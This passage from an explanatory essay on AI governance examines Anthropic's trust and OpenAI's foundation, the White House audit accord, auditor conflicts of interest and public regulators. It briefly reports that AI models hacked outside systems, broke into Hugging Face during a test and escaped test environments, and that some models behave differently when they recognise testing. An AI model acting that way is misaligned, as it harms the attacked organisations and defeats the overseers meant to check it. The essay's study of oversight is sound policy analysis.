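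In 2023 outside investors with enough stock could in principle have overruled the trust. Since the listing, they cannot win even an ordinary stockholder vote if the founders oppose them. The trust is now much safer from investors but remains exposed to the founders and their staff, the people it is supposed to check. They could not easily overrule it, though. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree, and thousands of employees may disagree with the founders, especially about safety. But if the founders and most of the staff want the same thing, the trust probably cannot stop them for long.

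The public has no right to enforce the trust. Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can take a negligent trustee to court, but this one serves a purpose rather than beneficiaries. Under the 2023 terms, if the trustees kept re-electing directors who ignored the mission, only the company and groups of stockholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could sue them.

### OpenAI before and after its crisis

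In 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had formal control of the commercial business, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

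An independent review later found that OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore didn't test whether a board could stop the release of a dangerous model. It does show that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little control if the staff will leave with him.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Before the change, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state and had agreed not to object if the company met certain conditions. Under the memorandum, the foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes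 to safety procedures and can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. OpenAI also made its promises to a public official who does not owe his position to the company, a feature that Anthropic's trust lacks. If OpenAI broke them, he could object on the public's behalf. But his successors may be less interested in doing so, and the parties to an agreement can usually renegotiate it.

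Aprill worries mainly that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company. They are supposed to put the mission first when they act for the foundation, but as company directors they also see how much money a release could make. If they conclude in that role that a model is ready, they are unlikely to change their minds when they meet as the foundation. OpenAI has taken some steps to address this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

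### A release that the overseers oppose

Staff testing a new model might conclude that its safeguards are too weak, while management wants to release it in ten days because a rival has just launched a better product.

At Anthropic, the testers and management would know first. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both. The trustees might hear about the dispute because they advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving the risks of AI. They can also request any information they reasonably need, but they have to know what to ask for, and the company can withhold some information, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as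 the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers is not among the examples given.

It is also unclear whether management would need the board's approval. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a release. The board could still step in, because it oversees the chief executive and can replace him. With all seven seats filled, that would take four votes. Suppose the three directors the trust did not elect side with management, and each of the other four is independently 80% likely to oppose the release. The chance that all four oppose it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

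A vacancy can reduce that chance to zero. Jay Kreps, one of the directors the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust had a right to elect a majority of the board, but his departure left three directors it had elected and three it had not. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, the trust's directors could have voted unanimously against a release and still lost.

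If the trust's own directors supported the release, it could remove them and elect others. The vote could be quick because the trust holds the only Class T share. Finding willing and qualified replacements within ten days would be much harder, judging by how long Kreps's seat stayed empty.

Anthropic's management would struggle to remove the objectors, however. The founders have no general power to remove directors whom the trust elected, and the trustees decide whether to re-elect one another. Management's main formal option would be to overrule the trust with the employees' help. The staff who raised the alarm have much less protection, since management can dismiss them.

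At OpenAI, Altman or someone designated to act for him would decide whether to release the model after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee could overrule that decision by ordering a halt. It could act within days if management's briefings had revealed the problem, because it would not have to persuade a majority of the commercial board or replace any directors. If management ignored the order, the foundation could replace the commercial directors, and the new directors could dismiss Altman. As in November 2023, the board would have the legal authority to do so, but employees might not support it.

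The committee's chair would be at greater risk of losing his position than a director elected by Anthropic's trust. The committee belongs to the foundation, so the foundation's board would probably decide whether he stayed, and many of its members also help to run the company whose launch the committee had just halted. The attorney general would have strong grounds to object if OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases, but would find it harder to object if the foundation quietly appointed a more agreeable chair.

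OpenAI's committee can therefore stop the company more directly, while people who object at Anthropic are harder to remove. OpenAI's design is probably better for a dispute that lasts ten days, provided that the committee gets accurate information. Anthropic's seems better suited to handling a decline in standards over several years, because the trust can gradually replace the directors who allow it.

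### Protection from investors, and its price

Defenders of these structures worry most about investors. Anthropic points out that the usual ways of holding directors to account all push them toward stockholders' financial interests, even when a decision could do enormous harm to people who own no stock. A public company without a trust or a founders' share could expect shareholders to vote against directors who delayed a lucrative model. The founders' votes should greatly weaken that threat. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They at least know the technology and the company's original aims better than most outside shareholders.

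The trust can protect directors from losing their seats, but it can't stop investors from pressuring the company by withholding funding. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic has redacted the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether delaying a major model by a few months would put the money at risk.

Giving founders extra votes is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with this arrangement have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. These figures suggest that founder control need not hurt investors, but they are weak evidence that it helps the public, because share prices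 do not measure the harms that Anthropic's trust is supposed to prevent.

Defenders also value room to adapt. In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others, and it phased in the trust's powers so it could correct mistakes. This is sensible for a new kind of institution, but the company has been running the experiment on itself. It chose the first trustees, kept the terms secret for three years and created the founders' share shortly before going public. Each step may have had a good reason, but outsiders could not check whether the changes made the trust stronger or weaker until the company published the documents.

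Secrecy is less of a problem at Anthropic now, though investors' contracts remain heavily redacted. OpenAI published its memorandum with California a year earlier, but Aprill says it is still hard to know how well such a company is governed, because the law requires so little disclosure. Readers also cannot learn from a charter or memorandum how people use the rules, including whether a safety committee asked difficult questions last month.

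Critics also doubt the trustees' independence. Frazier calls the selection of five people for such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' role in choosing the first trustees may have helped to preserve the mission but also raises questions about how independent those trustees are. Four new trustees have joined since then, so the founders' original choices matter less. But Shah still chairs the trust, the trustees must still consult the chief executive about new members, and people tend to choose successors who think as they do.

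The few precedents are discouraging. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on for-profit companies with "mission guardians" who can override investors. Only three companies had ever had them: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but in the two older ones the guardians came into conflict with people who controlled something the company needed. These were the investors and employees at OpenAI, and the parent company, Unilever, at Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's has accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism.

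OpenAI's staff had no formal say over the board in 2023 and got their way by threatening to quit. Anthropic's employee stock gives staff a vote on a few important matters, which they lose if they leave for a competitor, so they have a reason to stay and contest decisions within the rules. Their vote might also help the trust, if they refused to join the founders in overruling it. But most of the staff probably also own ordinary stock, and a delayed release could cost them money.

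Overseers have already used some of their powers. Anthropic's trustees have elected directors, chosen their own successors, and contributed a commentary to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. OpenAI's board has dismissed a chief executive, but the dismissal did not last. As far as outsiders know, the trust has never removed a director in a dispute about safety, and OpenAI's foundation has never replaced the commercial board. In 2025, Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. Anthropic's founders received their controlling share only in November 2026, so nobody has yet seen how they will use it when they disagree with the trust or with one another.

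## Can auditors be trusted when AI companies hire them?

Directors and trustees learn most of what they know about a company's models from its own staff. An outside auditor can give them a second source, and on September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies promised at the White House that each company would use one. The companies will choose these auditors themselves. In other industries, auditors chosen by their clients have often reported what the clients wanted to hear, but a large experiment in India shows that different rules can make auditors more honest.

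### The White House accord

The companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) names Trump and six executives as signatories: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, are not among them.

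The accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Each company undertakes to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems;
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work;
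4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company acts on them.

Under the clause quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so the audit is narrower than it first appears. For example, if a company sets its monitoring software to flag questions about fifty dangerous pathogens and the software reliably does so, an honest auditor can report that it operates as intended, even if it would miss a terrorist's question about a fifty-first.

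The auditor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't oblige the company to publish the findings or send them to the government. It also sets no penalty for breaking its commitments, including the promise to hire an auditor. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might still break consumer-protection law.

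The accord originally had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists some that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for the board committee to meet to review compliance. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

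The companies will thus hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An experienced auditor could use that month to help a company write better standards. But Avani Desai (2026), whose firm Schellman sells such audits, argues in *Schellman CEO* that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews.

### The argument over a voluntary start

Supporters of the accord can point out that nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model should include. A law passed in 2026 might require the wrong tests for years. The House of Representatives' task force on AI reported in December 2024, and by the time of the accord Speaker Mike Johnson was calling its principles and legislative proposals obsolete. The companies, by contrast, have agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. Zuckerberg described the accord as a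 start, and its text states that turning the measures into law may make sense later. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

The government has also followed up. Nine weeks after the signing, the task force had turned four undated promises into a short list of things outsiders can check. For example, journalists can check whether each company has an auditor on January 1 and question any that doesn't.

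Critics worry that the accord will replace a law instead of leading to one. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Trump still opposes federal legislation. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that reducing the risks takes legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions.

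News from the same day supports the critics. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff had noticed a problem and raised it, as internal teams are supposed to do under the accord. Executives could also dismiss an external auditor's report if only the company receives it.

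The case for flexibility is convincing for the tests themselves but much weaker for who may conduct them. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. None of these rules would need rewriting whenever a new model appeared. Desai's firm could gain business from them, but a commentary by another auditor, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), gives a reason to want them anyway: without a credible market, auditors who do the work properly lose business to those who don't.

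### How a client gets a favourable report

The conflict of interest begins before the audit, when the company selects an auditor. It can talk to several firms and find out how strict each would be. This can distort the result even if everyone is honest. Suppose five auditors would each make an honest estimate of how often a safeguard fails, and their estimates scatter randomly around the truth. If the company could predict which estimate would be the most favourable and hired that auditor, the published figure would on average be about 1.2 standard deviations too favourable.

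Next, the company and the auditor agree on what the audit will cover. Under the accord, the company also writes the standard, since the auditor checks the company's controls against its own intentions for them. A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. In Desai's example, customers read a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system.

The fee also gives an auditor a reason to go easy on its client. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a client and expects four more years of work if the client is satisfied. A harsh report that loses the client would cost the auditor $8 million. A soft report costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the harsh report is the better financial choice only if exposure would cost the auditor more than $160 million. If the chance is 20%, the figure falls to $40 million. If the client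 has no say over whether the auditor gets more work, the auditor no longer risks losing the $8 million, and a small penalty is enough to deter a soft report.

The client usually sees the findings first. It can dispute them, ask for softer wording or argue that a problem was outside the agreed scope. Some of these objections will be right, because auditors make mistakes. But the auditor knows that the person objecting will help decide whether to renew the contract. Companies rarely need to dismiss an auditor openly, because they can hire a different one the following year.

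### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to choose and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited the plant several times, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could close the plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new rules. The other half continued to choose and pay their auditors as before.

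Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose its own. Auditors received a fixed rate from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Engineers from technical colleges then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

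The engineers also measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from chimneys, but the true figure was 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed nearly nine out of ten violators. Their readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had simply written down a number that would pass.

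Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The researchers also measured emissions at plants in both groups at the end of the experiment, and found that those under the new rules had cut theirs by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator tended to reserve severe penalties for extreme violations.

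The researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the reverse. The auditor's financial incentives suggest that the two reinforce each other, since random assignment reduces what an auditor loses by being honest and repeat measurements make dishonesty more likely to be discovered. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

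### What carries over to AI

The arrangement in the accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, and in two respects it is weaker:

| | AI audits under the accord | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The company | The plant | A random draw |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | The plant | A central pool |
| Who sets the standard? | The company | The state | The state |
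| Who outside the client must receive the report? | Nobody | The regulator | The regulator |
| Who can decline to rehire the auditor? | The company | The plant | Nobody at the plant |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Nobody specified | Nobody routinely | Independent engineers |

AI companies could copy much of the experiment without waiting for better science. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. Few groups have the skills, and some would have conflicts of interest, such as a contract with a rival developer, so at first it might be wise to draw at random only from qualified groups without conflicts. The body would also have to vet the auditors for security, since a stolen model could do more harm than a leaked emissions reading.

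AI evaluations are harder to repeat than the chimney measurements in Gujarat, where the law set a numerical limit and a second engineer could put a probe into the same chimney. No agreed limit exists for how much help a frontier model may give with a cyberattack, for example. Two competent evaluators may get different results because one gave the model better tools or more time. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. If a re-check disagrees with the original audit, the auditor may have been dishonest or just less skilled, and a penalty for inaccuracy would punish the auditor in either case.

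A second team could repeat some parts of an AI audit, though, just as it could repeat a chimney reading. To check Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's trick prompts about cyberattacks, for example, the team could draw 200 fresh prompts of the same kind and try them on the same version of the model with the same settings. If the original figure was right, the second result would fall between about 88% and 95% roughly nineteen times out of twenty. A result of 75% would need an explanation. The team could also plant forbidden requests among ordinary ones and count how many the monitoring software caught. These checks would make it risky to misreport how a model's safeguards perform, but they would not prove that the model is safe.

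The experiment does not show that AI companies would have a reason to act on an honest audit. Plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because a regulator read the reports and could shut them down. An honest audit that only a board committee reads would give an AI company less reason to change, especially if its directors want the release to go ahead. Statutory inspectors could put some of the same pressure on AI companies if they were skilled and independent enough.

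### The rating agencies before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, their task was closer to that of AI auditors because they had to assess complicated products with little history. Since the 1970s, the agencies had earned most of their money from the issuers whose bonds they rated. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities, and many pension funds and other investors would buy only those with high ratings.

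A bank could show a proposed deal to several rating agencies, learn roughly how each would rate it, and hire the one with the most favourable view, a practice known as *ratings shopping*. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities rated triple-A that year.

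The conflict of interest doesn't explain all of those errors. The agencies' models relied on data from years when house prices were rising across the country, so even an agency with no interest in pleasing banks might have been too optimistic. But an agency that would lose business by being cautious had little reason to question a convenient assumption. The same could happen with AI, where evaluators have to make many judgments that outsiders can't easily show to be wrong.

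After the crisis, American legislators considered a remedy much like the one in Gujarat. In May 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign a rating agency to each new security of this kind, so that issuers could no longer choose. The final law only ordered a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system, so issuers kept the right to choose who rates their products.

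### METR's work inside Anthropic

Independence does little good if an evaluator can't see anything important. Many outside evaluators have had only a few days with a model shortly before launch, and have not seen how the company trained it or what its staff thought of the results. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's trustees must know what to ask for, a problem this could solve. An employee who reads internal discussions and talks to colleagues can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention. But the pledges remain voluntary, and an evaluator who works closely with a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. The four groups that began work inside OpenAI in November had not been there long enough by early December to show how well the arrangement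 works when they find something embarrassing.

Anthropic has already given METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, enough access to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR has said that it took no payment from developers for earlier evaluations, though it accepted free use of their models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it used the company's internal data to study whether AI was speeding up AI development. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

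That estimate matters because the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is also a doubling of the pace, though the two measures are not identical, since well-specified tasks are only part of what a model can do. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold. The company said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

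An outside group had therefore examined internal evidence supplied by Anthropic and publicly disagreed with the company on a question that affects which safeguards its own policy requires. This is considerably more than the accord requires, but it is only one case, and Anthropic had agreed to the assessment.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning properly, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because if the data showed which uses of AI had sped up research the most, a rival could copy them. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could make the same redactions, and readers of the public version have to trust METR that this isn't what happened.

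A reader who distrusts both organisations would need someone else to see the full evidence. Anthropic could let a second evaluator, not chosen by METR, read the unredacted version and publish a short statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A government inspector with a duty of confidentiality could do the same. Either arrangement would protect the company's secrets and restore a check similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

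### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a more ambitious role for private overseers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist, and Clark is one of Anthropic's founders, so his company would be among those buying the overseers' services. They think governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves lack democratic legitimacy.

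In a *regulatory market*, the government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and leaves the methods to licensed private regulators. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that its methods can achieve those outcomes. Every AI developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one. The regulator would set rules for its clients, monitor them and penalise violations. The government would watch the results and withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed.

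Competition between regulators is supposed to produce better methods. One regulator might require lengthy tests before each release, while another might develop software that monitors a model continuously and catches the same problems at half the cost. Developers would prefer the cheaper option, and the public would lose nothing as long as both met the government's target. A company that fails an audit under the accord can continue as before, but in a regulatory market its regulator could punish it, and the government could stop it from operating without a regulator.

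In 2025, a California bill, SB 813, proposed a similar system in which the state would have designated private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom supported the bill, which stalled in the legislature that year.

The main objection is that companies would shop for the most lenient regulator, as banks did for ratings. More competition could make this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave more generous ratings as their rival Fitch gained market share. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults.

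Hadfield and Clark propose that the government hold private regulators accountable for outcomes, which nobody did effectively with the rating agencies. A lenient regulator would lose its licence if its clients caused more accidents. This should work for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, because a year of data would show which regulator was failing.

Judging regulators by their results works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a combined 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 5% chance. The strict regulator will get through five years without a disaster about 95% of the time, and the lenient one about 77% of the time. After five years without a disaster, the government would have learned very little about which regulator was strict, even though the lenient one allowed five times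 as much risk. The lenient regulator would probably also have gained clients.

The government would have to judge such regulators on something it can observe earlier, such as near misses or how well safeguards perform in surprise tests by officials. It would be using private regulators because it lacks technical skills, but it would need many of those same skills to judge them. It could manage with fewer experts if it tested only a sample of models. It would also have to be willing to withdraw the licence of a regulator chosen by several of the country's most valuable companies.

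## Can a public regulator stay independent of the companies it regulates?

A government with enough experts to judge private regulators could also inspect AI developers itself. The law can let a public regulator inspect a company's premises, fine it, forbid it to sell a product and compel it to hand over evidence. No auditor or trustee has these powers. A regulator can punish a developer for withholding a test result, while an auditor can only protest or resign. Companies therefore have a strong reason to influence whoever holds these powers. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public.

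### How the United States stops a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Before testing a new drug on people, a company must submit its plans to the agency, which has 30 days to put the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company must provide substantial evidence that it is safe and that it works, normally from controlled trials. FDA scientists re-examine the data themselves, and inspectors visit factories. The agency aims to decide most standard applications in about ten months, but if a decision is late, the company must still wait for approval before selling the drug.

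Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back, which restarted the 60 days each time. She was still refusing in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. A less stubborn reviewer could have let thalidomide onto the market by doing nothing. Congress then changed the law so that every new drug needs the FDA's explicit approval.

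The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge. A drug company with results like that would have to keep testing, whereas an AI developer in the United States can usually release its model.

Removing a drug already on sale is harder for the FDA. The agency must first give the manufacturer notice and the chance of a hearing, unless the health secretary finds an imminent hazard. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births, on preliminary evidence. A larger trial, reported in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the manufacturer objected, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

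If the FDA rejects a company's drug, the company can appeal within the agency and then to a federal court, which accepts the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. People who think the agency has approved something dangerous have fewer options. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected doctors' challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors could not show that the rules had injured them. Fear of lawsuits should therefore make the agency more careful about refusing drugs than about approving them. Fear of blame has the opposite effect, because people harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than people who died while an effective drug was awaiting approval.

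### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug has a fixed formula and a list of approved uses, but developers keep updating AI models and customers connect them to new tools, so a model that was safe in March may be able to do something quite different in June. Doctors can prescribe drugs for uses the FDA has not approved, but they are trained and accountable for the choice, unlike most people who find a new use for a chatbot.

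Drug trials are good at measuring fairly common effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a side effect, statisticians can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. By the same rule, showing that a model gives catastrophic help in fewer than one conversation in ten million would take about 30 million realistic test conversations without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of conversation the testers had thought of.

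Unlike a drug in a laboratory freezer, an AI model can do harm before it is sold. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so approval at the point of sale would have come too late. The FDA's control over human trials is a better precedent than its approval of drugs for sale, because companies need permission before they take a dangerous step in development. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a developer gives a highly capable model access to the internet or lets its own staff use it widely.

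Withdrawing an AI model is also less reliable than withdrawing a drug. When the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop stocking it and existing supplies run out. But if a developer has published a model's *weights* (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone who has downloaded them can keep making copies.

Ten months is also a long time in AI. Only five months passed between Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview and OpenAI's launch of Astra. A regulator could approve a developer's safety procedures and then inspect how the developer follows them, instead of reviewing every update. This would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. As in drug approval, the regulator could still require the company to make the case for safety and show government scientists the underlying data, since neither requirement depends on chemistry.

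### Powers on paper and powers used

No government had a system like this for AI in late 2026, but the European Union had the widest powers. On August 2 of that year, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office begins a case by demanding documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model with the help of independent experts and access to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

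Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need the Commission's approval before a release. The AI Office therefore has to notice a problem and build a case itself, whereas the FDA can leave the burden of proof to the applicant.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information or denies access to a model. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

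The maximum fine for a large developer, 3% of turnover, is about eleven days' sales. If a company with sales of €50 billion a year sees a 20% chance of that fine for skipping a risk assessment, its expected fine is €300 million. The fine alone would not deter the company if launching sooner would earn it more. A recall would cost it far more, but the Commission may hesitate to take a product away from millions of European users.

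The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a technical dialogue with the company as its "first tool of choice". In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the models that had hacked outside organisations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

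The EU's AI Act may not cover these incidents because it exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether that exemption includes models that escape from a test environment. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Legal experts have questioned that argument. If it fails, the EU will have strong powers over products but weak ones over the research stage, when these models did their damage.

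The AI Office is also small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The companies the office regulates also have the backing of a powerful government. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

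Past enforcement suggests that the Commission will persist but act slowly. The Digital Services Act's rules for large online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The first fine, €120 million, came two years later. The Commission has also applied this older law to AI. In January 2026, it began investigating X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

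California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require a licence or let the state block a release. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation.

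The law makes a developer keep its published promises, but the developer still writes them and can avoid disputes over compliance by promising less. In an early dispute, reported by Fortune in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

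The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no special authority over AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On October 14 it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

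These demands are more serious than the FTC's earlier AI inquiries because they can lead to a lawsuit. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to provide information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it questioned seven companies about children's use of chatbots (Axios, *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*, 2025). Both inquiries used a power to study markets, and the resulting reports can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

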